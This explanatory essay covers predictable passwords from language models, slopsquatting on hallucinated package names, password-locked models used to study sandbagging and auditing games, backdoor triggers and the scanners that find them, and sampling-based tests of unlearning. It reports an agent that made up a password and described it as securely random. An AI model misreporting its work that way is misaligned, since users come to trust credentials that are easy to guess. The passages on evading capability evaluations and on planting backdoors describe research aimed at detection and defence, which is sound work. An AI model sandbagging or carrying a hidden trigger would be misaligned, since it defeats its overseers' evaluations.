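But adding up the entropy of each position is only correct if the characters are independent. When one character helps to predict another, their combined entropy is less than the sum. In this list, all 26 passwords that begin with a capital G have the same next seven characters. Positions two to eight contribute about 8.4 bits when counted separately, but only about 0.6 once you know the first character. Treating the first eight characters as a single unit brings the total down from 27 bits to about 20, and characters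 in the second half of the password also depend on one another.

The small sample, by contrast, makes the figure too low, because fifty passwords will miss some of the rarer characters and make each position look more predictable than it is. The usual first correction adds (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits to each position, where K is the number of different characters seen there and N is the number of samples. That is 0.09 bits for the first position, where seven letters appeared in 50 passwords, and about 1.5 bits over all 16 positions. The true correction may be larger, because K leaves out the characters that never appeared, but the error from ignoring dependence between positions looks much bigger.

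Treating each whole password as a single outcome avoids the problem of dependence. This gives only 4.0 bits, but the estimate depends heavily on the sample size, because fifty samples cannot show more than log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, even if they come from a perfect random generator. Bonneau had the same problem with 69 million samples. The estimates of Shannon entropy were still rising as the sample grew, while the min-entropy had settled at a much smaller sample size.

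| Estimate for the 50 Claude Opus 4.6 passwords | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| 16 random characters from a set of 70 | 98 |
| Irregular's sum over separate positions | 27 |
| The same sum with the first eight characters as one unit | about 20 |
| Shannon entropy of whole passwords in the sample (at most 5.6) | 4.0 |
| Min-entropy, from the favourite's share of 36% | 1.5 |

The data can support only the last row. The most common password appeared in 18 of the 50 samples, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 50%. That puts the min-entropy between 1.0 and 2.1 bits for this model, prompt and temperature. Learning about rare passwords would take many more samples, but 50 are enough to show that one password is very common.

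Irregular could examine GPT-5.2's probabilities directly because OpenAI's service returns them for the five most likely tokens at each step. In these passwords, a token is usually one character. For one 20-character password, Irregular computed the entropy at each step, given the characters already written. Entropy was highest at the first step, at about 2.2 bits, and below 1 bit at most of the others. At one step, the model gave a single digit a probability of 99.7%. The total entropy was about 20 bits.

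This method correctly accounts for how each character depends on the earlier ones. Averaged over many passwords, the total would equal the true entropy, apart from the missing tokens. But Irregular applied it to only one password, which began with a capital V even though a lowercase v was far more likely. The later characters could be more or less predictable after a different opening, so an estimate from one password may be off by several bits in either direction.

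The figure is too low because Irregular counted all the tokens outside the top five as a single character. At the first step, those tokens held 18.7% of the probability. Assuming the same 70 characters, spreading that probability evenly over the other 65 would raise the step's entropy by 1.1 bits, from 2.2 to 3.3. This is the largest possible error at the first step, and the error would be much smaller at steps where the model was nearly certain.

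So 20 bits is a reasonable rough estimate of the Shannon entropy of GPT-5.2's passwords, and 27 bits is probably too high for Claude Opus 4.6's. Massey and Pliam showed that Shannon entropy can't be converted directly into a number of guesses, so Irregular shouldn't equate 20 bits with about a million tries.

### What an attacker would face

For Claude Opus 4.6, the sample gives a better estimate of the chances. One guess succeeds about 36% of the time. The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next observation will be new as the share of observations that occurred only once. Here 26 of the 50 passwords occurred once, so the next password has roughly a 52% chance of being new, and trying all 30 known passwords should succeed about 48% of the time. The later run, with four hits out of ten, is consistent with this estimate. How hard the remaining half are to guess is unknown, and they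 could take anywhere from thousands of guesses to far more than anyone could make.

A limit on failed logins gives little protection to a password that an attacker has a one-in-three chance of guessing on the first try. It should help more with passwords from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, where no single password was that common. Attackers with a stolen database of hashed passwords face no such limit, and NIST notes that they can compute many billions of hashes per second, although a deliberately slow hash greatly reduces that rate. Irregular's remark that a 27-bit password would be cracked within seconds assumes a fast hash.

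These odds also assume that the attacker knows which model wrote the password and roughly what the user asked for. If only one account in a thousand on a website has a password from this model and prompt, the model's most common password opens about 0.036% of all accounts, which corresponds to 11.4 bits. The passwords people most often choose would be better guesses. The attacker's odds improve when there are clues to where the password came from, as with a program whose code was visibly written by a particular AI tool.

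There is some evidence that people use these passwords. Irregular searched the code-sharing site GitHub for fragments typical of Claude and Gemini passwords and found dozens of matches, including test code and setup instructions. Irregular doesn't report how many of the matches protected anything real.

The favourite password would also satisfy the formal parts of NIST's current guideline. It has 16 characters, one more than the minimum, and before Irregular published it there was little reason to put it on a list of banned passwords. But the guideline calls for passwords to be chosen by the user or "assigned randomly", and a password written by a chatbot fits neither description well.

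### Can't the model just call a random generator?

Many computers come with a cryptographic random generator, a program whose output no feasible computation can distinguish from uniform random bits. A coding agent, a language model that can run commands, can call one in a single line. The model then only copies the result, so its tendencies don't affect how hard the password is to guess. Several readers made similar points in reply to *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (Schneier, 2026), which drew attention to Irregular's results. One wrote that their model had used such a generator without being asked.

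Irregular found that agents sometimes did so, and that small changes in wording could make the difference:

- Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually wrote the password itself when it ran on Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6 it usually called a secure generator if the user asked it to "generate" a password, but went back to writing its own if the user asked it to "suggest" one.
- Google's Gemini-CLI showed the same split between the two verbs.
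- OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex at its highest reasoning setting, sometimes used a secure generator. On several occasions it made up the password and described it in its reasoning as a strong random one.

Irregular gives no counts for these tests, so one can't say how often each agent got it right.

Passwords that nobody asked for are more worrying. An agent that sets up a database needs a password for it, and may write one into a configuration file without the user noticing. Irregular found that some agents often generated a password properly when asked for a "secure" database server, but could make one up when asked for a server and then asked to configure its main user. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, also tended to make up a password when it registered an account on a website.

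Users couldn't judge the risk from the models' explanations either. Gemini 3 Pro warned users not to use the password it gave them, saying that the password had passed through servers, but it didn't mention that the password might be easy to guess.

Irregular goes further and calls the weakness of directly written passwords "unfixable by prompting or temperature adjustments". Its tests are too small to establish this, since they cover few prompts and only ten samples at a higher temperature. A model could also, in principle, give 70 characters equal probability at each step. Developers could train it to do that, and the password would then be as unpredictable as the random numbers used for sampling. But a user can't tell from one password whether the model did this, and a strength meter can't detect it either, as the rating of around 100 bits shows. Irregular sensibly recommends getting passwords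 from a password manager or the operating system and replacing any that a model may have written.

All of these results come from models of late 2025 and early 2026. No one seems to have systematically retested the models of late 2026, and the mixed trends in Parikh's census give little basis for predicting the results. The closest thing to a retest is an informal trial in which one of Schneier's readers could not get Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeat a password, although the first 50 all began with a capital letter. The reader seems to have asked for them as a batch, and a model can avoid repeating passwords already in the conversation. Irregular used a fresh conversation for each password, which is closer to 50 strangers each asking for one.

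## Can outsiders predict the package names that models invent?

Programmers rarely write all their own code, so they install packages, which are bundles of reusable code that other people publish by name in a public registry. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. A single command with the package's name downloads it and any other packages it needs. Anyone with an email address can publish under an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads.

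Language models that write code sometimes name a package that doesn't exist. The install command usually fails, but if someone has since registered that name, the command installs their code, which may be malicious. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026).

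The attack would almost never work if models invented package names uniformly at random, as the counting argument assumes. There are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible ten-character names made of letters and digits, so an attacker who registered a million of them would have a one-in-3.7-billion chance of having registered the next one a model invented.

An attacker can run the model too. They can ask it ordinary programming questions, note which of the package names it gives are missing from the registry, and register those. This is easier than guessing a password, because each registered name remains a guess against every user of the model, and failed guesses don't lock the attacker out. Registration is free, and Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, estimates that asking each of five models about 40,000 questions cost $1,160.

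### Does the same name come back?

The baseline study is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024). They collected 576,000 code samples from three commercial GPT models and 13 open models. About half the prompts were questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from any install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original task.

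The models gave 2.23 million package names, and 19.7% of them were missing from registry lists dated January 2024. The rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

Spracklen and colleagues tested how often an invented name recurs by taking 500 prompts that had produced one and running each prompt ten more times. The name came back more than once for 58% of the prompts, including 43% for which it came back every time. For 39%, it never came back. These figures imply that, on average, the name appeared in between 46% and 57% of the repeats. An attacker who has seen an invented name once therefore has roughly an even chance of seeing it again by running the same prompt once more.

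Invented names may repeat less often in ordinary use. In the main test, the requests for package names ran at a temperature of 0.01, which is almost greedy decoding. If the repeated requests used the same setting, some names came back every time because sampling had little chance of producing another. But an invented name is often the model's most likely answer, not just an accident of random sampling. When the researchers restricted four of the models to their more likely tokens, the rate of invented names rose slightly.

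Someone who could not run the model would have a harder time guessing the names. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two single-character edits of a real package's name, and 48.6% were at least six edits away. These measurements don't support Hillah and colleagues' description of the names in this study as clustering around those of real packages. Checking the names of real JavaScript packages would help a little, since 8.7% of the invented Python names matched one.

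### Names that several models invent

An attacker also needs to know which model the victim uses. In the 2024 study, 81% of the different invented names came from only one model, even though models often resemble each other in open-ended writing. But that percentage counts each name once, however often it appeared, and a name that appeared only once in the study can only have come from one model. The other 19%, which more than one model invented, probably make up a larger share of the invented names that users see.

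Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Across 199,840 answers, invented names made up between 3.6% (Haiku) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of each model's package mentions. The open model, DeepSeek, was no longer an outlier at 4.8%.

The comparison with 2024 is only approximate. Churilov took names from import statements and install commands, whereas Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list packages, which produces far more names per answer. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the 2026 models may have seen them in training.

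Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates, from 4.6% to 6.1%. They compared the names with package lists from 2025, so a package published between then and the test in April 2026 counted as invented. They also counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package and the code inside it can have different names. For example, programmers install "beautifulsoup4" but import "bs4".

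For version 4, published in November 2026, Churilov removed known import names of real packages and looked up the remaining 2,464 candidates in the live registries. Churilov ran two independent lookups for each name, repeated both at least 12 hours later, and counted the name as absent only if all four agreed. A name that did exist still counted as invented if its package was created after the model's answer. These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

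There were 2,282 different invented names left, and all five models had produced 104 of them. (Earlier versions reported 127.) These 104 are less than 5% of the names but 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). Each appeared 26 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for the others. Just over half of the 104 are a single edit away from the name of a registered package, so someone who knew only the real names would have more success guessing these.

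An attacker could not register all 104 names. Four of them belong to a *scope*, a prefix that npm reserves for one organisation. PyPI also blocks some names, and its security team reported that outsiders could register 41 of the PyPI names on Churilov's earlier list. The 42% may be too high for new prompts, because Churilov identified the shared names from the same answers used to calculate it.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) seems to contradict this. It ran prompts from real chatbot conversations through newer models and found that they tended to make one-off mistakes instead of all inventing the same package. Both findings can be true. Even a name that all five of Churilov's models invented came up only about once in 7,700 answers on average, so a collection of ordinary conversations could easily miss it.

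In Churilov's data, prompts written from package descriptions produced invented names at roughly twice the rate of prompts taken from Stack Overflow questions. Hillah and colleagues found a rate near zero on a set of realistic coding tasks after allowing for import names, and they call slopsquatting a "tail-risk problem". An invented name can therefore be easy to predict for a particular prompt but rare across everything programmers ask.

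### Do attackers register these names?

Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) appeared in a registry within about six months. One of these packages carried malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation of the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22.

It's hard to tell whether 1.1% is a lot, because people constantly publish packages under plausible names and some of these registrations may be coincidences. To find out, we would need to know how often people register equally plausible names that no model had invented, which the study didn't measure.

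The list of shared names was accidentally left in a public repository from 30 April 2026 until November, which allowed a different test. Churilov had sent the list privately to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket on 29 April. If attackers were looking for such lists, they should have registered more of the published names than of similar unpublished ones. Churilov compared the published names with names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matching the groups by frequency and length. People had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones.

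Publishing the list had no detectable effect, but the test could only have detected a large one. It had an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to about 10.5%, and a much smaller chance of detecting a doubling. Few people may have seen the list, since one archived copy had 20 downloads and one other user had copied the repository. An attacker who can query the models also doesn't need a published list.

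At least 23 names that the models suggested, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI, had previously been used for malware that the registries removed. Churilov does not count these among the 2,282 invented names, because the npm names were taken when the models suggested them and the PyPI packages have no surviving creation dates. Models therefore recommend some names that attackers have used, but this does not show that the attackers got those names from models. An attacker imitating a popular package and a model getting that package's name wrong could independently produce the same name.

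Reports of attacks in progress have the same problem. In August 2026, someone published hundreds of malicious npm packages within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware attributes the campaign to slopsquatting in the title of its report, *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*, but writes in the text only that the packages "appear to use AI slop squatted, or randomly generated typo-squatting package names". The Hacker News (2026) kept that qualification. Loupia's (2026) headline, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, states as fact that the packages exploit AI hallucinations. Red Hot Cyber says that the operators of another npm campaign, PhantomRaven, tracked the names that models invent and registered them.

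One could test such claims by sampling popular models and checking whether they produce the attackers' names more often than the names used in ordinary typo-based attacks. None of these reports includes that comparison. There is good evidence that outsiders can predict many invented names, but little evidence so far that attackers often exploit them.

### What developers and registries can do

Checking that a package exists does not protect a developer once an attacker has registered the name. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested small models that run on a user's own computer and found that 90 of the 179 names their detector flagged were already on PyPI. Of those 90, 54 are names that code correctly uses to import a well-known library, so the paper overstates the danger when it describes the registered names as squats or low-quality lookalikes. A developer who mistakes an import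 name for a package name could still install the wrong package, and an existence check would not prevent it.

The date a package was first registered is more informative. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) treats a package as invented if that date falls after the model's knowledge cutoff, since the model could not have learned about the package in training. A developer can apply the same rule before installing anything. It will sometimes flag a legitimate new package, especially if the model found it through a web search, so a flag is only a reason to look more closely.

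Hillah and colleagues use a package's age, number of releases, author and description to estimate the probability that the name is a hallucination or an attack. In 1,734 code samples, their method raised ten flags that a simple registry check had missed, all for the same two packages. It gave them a probability of about 30%, and both may be legitimate. That is enough to justify a manual review but not an automatic block.

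Model developers can reduce how often their models invent package names. Spracklen and colleagues tested ways to do this on two open models. Fine-tuning on answers that contained only real packages cut DeepSeek Coder's rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Adding the names of relevant real packages to the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged, cut the rate only to 12.2%. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the same approach reduced the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, some of them very small. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented names by monitoring the model as it generates text. Any method that relies on a list of real packages needs a list that attackers can't add to. Package popularity can help in choosing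 what to include, but Spracklen and colleagues warn that such a list needs constant updating.

Registries can block names before anyone misuses them. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names, and npm replaces some malicious packages with placeholders so nobody else can take their names. According to Loupia, npm has also stopped running packages' installation scripts automatically, which removes a common way to infect a computer. The packages in the August campaign got around this by running their code when a program loaded them.

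Blocking is practical because the invented names are concentrated. The 100 unscoped names that all five of Churilov's models invented would be a short addition to the registries' lists. The rest are harder to block in advance because there are thousands of them and new prompts will produce more, but each one gives an attacker far fewer chances of reaching a victim.

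## Does an unguessable password keep a model's ability locked away?

Researchers train a *password-locked model* to show an ability only when the prompt contains a chosen password. Without the password, the model performs like a much weaker one.

Researchers build these models to test safety evaluations. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer systems. A model that performs below its true ability, a behavior called *sandbagging*, would look safer than it is. When an ordinary model scores poorly, nobody knows how much more it could do, but researchers can measure a locked model's true ability by entering the password. They can then check whether an evaluator without the password discovers the same ability.

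Someone who can change a locked model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may not need the password to reach the locked ability, even if the password is 128 random bits. The weights contain the ability whether or not the password is in the prompt, whereas an encrypted file is unreadable without its key.

### How researchers lock a model

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) ran the original experiment in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned open models on examples that gave a strong answer when the prompt contained the password and an answer from a smaller, weaker model when it didn't.

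The default password was an ordinary English sentence, placed before and after the problem. To stop the model from responding to just any extra text, the researchers put a wrong password in 80% of the weak examples. The wrong passwords included other English sentences, chess openings and random identifiers.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weaker model it imitates | Good answers needed to restore most of the ability |
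| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | often one |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia-1B | often one |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia-1B | a few, with a gap remaining |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | a few hundred |

### A few good answers remove the lock

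The last column of the table shows how the locked models did after fine-tuning on correct answers, with no password in the prompts. For code and mathematics, GPT-4 wrote the answers. On the three tasks with long answers, 512 examples worked little better than four. A single worked solution can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability.

The exam questions needed more examples, probably because each example carries so little information, as Roger and Greenblatt suggest in a post about the results. The answer to a four-option question conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while a page of working code shows in much more detail how the model should behave.

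Greenblatt and colleagues tried several passwords and found that the choice made very little difference to how well the lock worked or how easily fine-tuning removed it. They also tried a lock without a password, in which a model solved mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with a different notation, and it was just as easy to remove.

In another test, each subject had its own password. Training on 512 good answers from a single subject usually restored ability in the others about as well as training on 512 answers drawn from all subjects, which suggests that the passwords weren't protecting the abilities. However, the results varied by subject on the exam questions, and the separate passwords had locked the abilities less effectively to begin with.

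The quality of the answers mattered much more. When the examples came from Llama 7B, an older model that is often wrong, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. On the task of explaining errors, a large gap remained even with good examples, perhaps because their style was hard for the model to imitate.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether these locks were weak only because a short round of fine-tuning had created them. They trained small models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers, locking some throughout training and others afterwards. The models locked throughout training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards, but the number was still small.

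### Reinforcement learning needs a success to start from

An evaluator may have no good answers to show the model but still be able to recognise one, for example by running a program on test cases. The evaluator can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Training can strengthen only answers that the model happens to produce, and researchers call the search for high-scoring answers *exploration*.

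Suppose a locked model still answers correctly 1% of the time. The probability that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. If the model answers correctly one time in a billion, that probability falls to about one in 16 million.

In expert iteration, one of the methods that Greenblatt and colleagues used, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64. At a success rate of 1%, a round yields about six correct answers, so about a tenth of the chosen 64 are correct. If the model learned to reproduce that mixture, its success rate would rise to 10%. The next round would then yield about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the whole training set. Real training won't follow these numbers exactly, but a small success rate can grow quickly in this way. At a success rate of one in a billion, even the 32,000 answers of the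 full run have only about a 0.003% chance of including a correct one, so there are almost certainly no correct answers to train on.

This calculation depends on the total probability that the locked model gives to all good answers, not on the number of possible answers.

The experiments fit this account. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and explain errors when the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. It did worse on mathematics, where the weak model, Pythia-1B, almost never finds a solution. *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* (Krasheninnikov, 2024) compares Pythia models with 7 billion, 1 billion and 400 million parameters as the weak model, and likewise reports that success depended heavily on which one was used.

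The researchers also made locked models that imitate a source drawing each token from the same random distribution, regardless of the problem. Such a source would almost never write a correct program, so this comes close to what the counting argument assumes. Reinforcement learning failed to find good answers by exploring from there. One run scored above chance after its first round, which the researchers found very surprising and could not fully explain. Good demonstrations still unlocked these models, with only slightly more examples than usual.

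Anything that raises the starting probability helps. Fine-tuning a locked model on a few answers of middling quality before reinforcement learning often let the model reach a high score in fewer steps. Giving partial credit, instead of only marking answers right or wrong, also sped up learning somewhat. But for code it eventually made the results worse, because the programs with the most credit were not always correct.

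### When could a lock hold?

A password lock could hold if the evaluator has no good demonstrations and the model almost never produces a good answer without the password. It could also hold if the evaluator can't tell good answers from bad ones. Both problems are more likely when the model's abilities exceed those of human experts, because nobody can write the demonstrations and the answers may be hard to judge. An evaluator who can only prompt the model, and can't train it, is in an even weaker position.

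One of the researchers had predicted much of this in 2023. He or she expected good demonstrations to remove a lock very quickly, which proved correct, and reinforcement learning to fail sometimes. In small early tests of reinforcement learning, models locked into leaving out the later numbers in long sums barely improved, while models that had learned to write lukewarm product reviews soon began writing five-star ones. Reinforcement learning also worked in some of the larger experiments of 2024 and failed in others, mainly where the weak model was very weak.

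The transfer between passwords went further than expected. The 2023 prediction was only that unlocking one task might unlock another. Roger and Greenblatt write that they chose some locking techniques because they thought these might prevent such transfer. They treat the results as moderate evidence that models could not sandbag effectively on tasks of this kind if evaluators used countermeasures. Krasheninnikov draws a weaker conclusion from the reinforcement learning results than from the demonstrations.

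This caution is reasonable because a locked model has seen many strong answers in training, which may make its ability easier to recover than that of a model that hides its ability for other reasons. The weak models had also learned to imitate strong answers, however badly, so there were some successes for reinforcement learning to reward. A model that sandbagged deliberately might avoid producing any successes.

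A third prediction from 2023 was that prompting alone would not reveal a locked ability. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test it because they had made no special effort to build locks that resist clever prompts.

### Can evaluators tell which models are locked?

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of them locked, and a blue team tried to identify the locked ones. Both locked models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

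The first, called Cedar, underperformed on most tasks. Its password was a string of reserved tokens that the original model had never used in training. The second, called Oak, underperformed only on computer security challenges. It did well on them if the description of its software tools was indented by two spaces, and badly if it was indented by the usual four. The number of possible passwords doesn't show that someone guessing strings would probably never think of this, or that an evaluator whose software happened to use two spaces would have unlocked Oak by accident.

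In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five correctly, while coin flips would average two and a half. It suspected all three harmless models and declared only Cedar, which was not harmless, fit for release. The team had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and some prompts improved harmless models more than Cedar. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, flagged Cedar, but the team did not trust them enough to act on the result.

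In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on one correct demonstration of a task restored its full performance on that task, and the team became 96% confident that Cedar was sandbagging. The team also stopped suspecting one harmless model. But it stopped suspecting Oak too, which it had correctly suspected in the first phase, and in the end two of its five judgments were correct.

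The mistake about Oak shows a limit of the earlier results on transfer. The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on security challenges, so it trained Oak on other tasks and saw no improvement on the security ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had taken their demonstrations from subjects where the model was locked. Oak was not locked on the tasks the blue team used, so training on them did little to unlock it. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one correct security demonstration, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

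The password raised that score by only 13 points. Training had therefore done more than unlock hidden ability, and an evaluator who saw the larger gain from training would have overestimated how much Oak was hiding. Harmless models sometimes improved with training as well. One gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and most became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, so the models could copy the winning moves. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers train a model on the task itself before measuring its ability.

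The game involved one blue team and ten models, counting the practice round, so it can't give reliable detection rates. The red team also built the locks into the models. A model that had to work out for itself when to underperform might reveal the underperformance in its written reasoning, or it might resist training better. Researchers still use password-locked models to develop new methods, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes still give different results on different models.

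### Secret triggers planted in training

A *backdoor* works in the opposite direction. An attacker trains a model to misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that correctly names capital cities even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the question begins with a certain two-word phrase, however, the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. The model shows nothing unusual on questions without the phrase.

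The counting argument seems to favour the attacker here. A defender who suspects a backdoor can't try every possible phrase, and may not know what misbehaviour to look for. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker could have planted any of 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, seven-token outputs.

Shen and colleagues found a way to avoid searching whole sequences. Training a model to produce one fixed output makes each token of that output a strong cue for the next, even when the trigger is absent. Given the first token, a backdoored model tends to supply the rest, so a defender can start from each of the 32,000 possible first tokens. Across 153 models, this method scored 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every backdoored model is rated more suspicious than every clean one. Five earlier methods averaged 0.61. It did less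 well in tests by Microsoft researchers, detecting between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three families and failing to finish within 24 hours on a fourth.

Triggers are also easier to hit than their length implies, because inexact versions often work. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained models to respond to a five-token trigger and tested random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three or more tokens usually did, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ five-token strings, but if one token is enough, a defender needs at most 100,000 tries. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger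 could bring out the harmful behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the trigger more exact by also training the model to ignore near misses. The decoy passwords in the 2024 experiments served a similar purpose. So an exact trigger may be possible, but a defender or attacker would have to measure how exact it is.

### Do models reveal their own triggers?

A model learns its trigger from examples that contain it, and language models tend to memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models often reproduced these examples, including the trigger, when given almost no prompt. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of such outputs on average, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

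They built a scanner that collects these outputs, picks out recurring fragments and checks which of them change the model's behaviour. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the misbehaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In most of the five failures, its best candidate was a piece of the planted sentence instead of the trigger. It also detected five of six models whose trigger made them write insecure code, although one of the working triggers it found looked nothing like the real one.

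The test conditions probably helped the scanner. In the fixed-sentence experiments, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced its training prompts at random would produce the trigger about half the time. If an attacker poisoned a much smaller share of the examples, the model might reproduce the trigger less often. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. None of this evidence covers backdoors whose protection depends on cryptographic assumptions.

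The scanner also depends on the trigger being a particular string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by prompts that express an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one related to this theme, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. When the study ranked the texts by a signal from inside the model, that one came second, but the first and third were meaningless strings of numbers.

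Knowing what a backdoor does is not always enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues used that knowledge to search for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They found the triggers in simple demonstration models but not in more realistic settings.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared methods on a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to escape detection. Some methods could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably found the backdoor. The searches were more likely to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model misbehave without any planted trigger. So a defender who finds a prompt that makes a suspect model misbehave still has to test whether it also makes a clean model misbehave.

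## Has a model forgotten something if its usual answer no longer reveals it?

Unlike the designers of a password-locked model, who want its hidden ability to survive, developers who use *unlearning* want a trained model that no longer holds or reveals chosen information. They may need to delete a person's private data, settle a copyright dispute or remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Training a new model without the material usually costs too much, so they adjust the existing one. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) groups the methods by what they do. Some lower the probability of the unwanted answers, and others scramble the model's internal activity when the topic comes up. Developers can also train a model to give a replacement answer or to refuse, or they can leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs.

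To test the result, researchers ask the model about the removed material, often with one of three benchmarks:

- TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them and then make it unlearn some, such as 20 authors with 400 questions.
- MUSE-News asks about facts from BBC articles.
- WMDP has multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security.

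Tests of unlearning nearly always use greedy decoding, which produces only one answer per question. Suppose unlearning cuts the probability that a model gives the right answer from 90% to 1%. Greedy decoding then produces a different answer, and the model passes the test. But 1% is still very high for a single answer when the model could write 10¹⁰⁰ other strings. Most deployed models sample their answers, so they can still give the removed one.

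### Looking at the whole distribution

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, gave the first formal treatment of this problem. They sample many answers to a question and score each from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals. From these scores they compute an upper limit on the leakage that holds with a chosen confidence, 99% in their experiments. If each answer is scored only as leaking or not leaking, the limit applies to the probability that the next answer leaks.

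They tried this on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had made to unlearn Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the knowledge was gone. With sampling, the upper limit on the chance of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions. That limit is only slightly higher than the observed leak rate. With 1,024 answers per question, the number they normally drew, it passes 10% only when about 80 answers, or 8%, leak. An answer counted as a leak if it contained a keyword, and the experiment had no model trained without the books to show how often a guess would contain it.

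On a single TOFU question, Scholten and colleagues also found unlearning methods that had identical greedy scores but very different spreads over 1,024 samples.

### The most revealing of k answers

A user can ask the same question many times. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the expected score of the most revealing of k sampled answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

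Each S is the score of one answer. If the score is yes or no and every answer leaks with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k answers leaks. When p is 1%, that chance is 72% over 128 answers.

To estimate leak@k, Reisizadeh and colleagues draw n = 200 answers to each question and count the number that leak, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one leak, which is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For graded scores, they apply the same formula at every threshold between 0 and 1 and integrate the results. The estimate is right on average but rough for any one question. With k = 128, one leak among the 200 answers gives an estimate of 64%, and two give 87%. Averaging over 400 questions removes most of the noise, and in 25 repeats of the whole measurement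 the standard deviation was below one percentage point.

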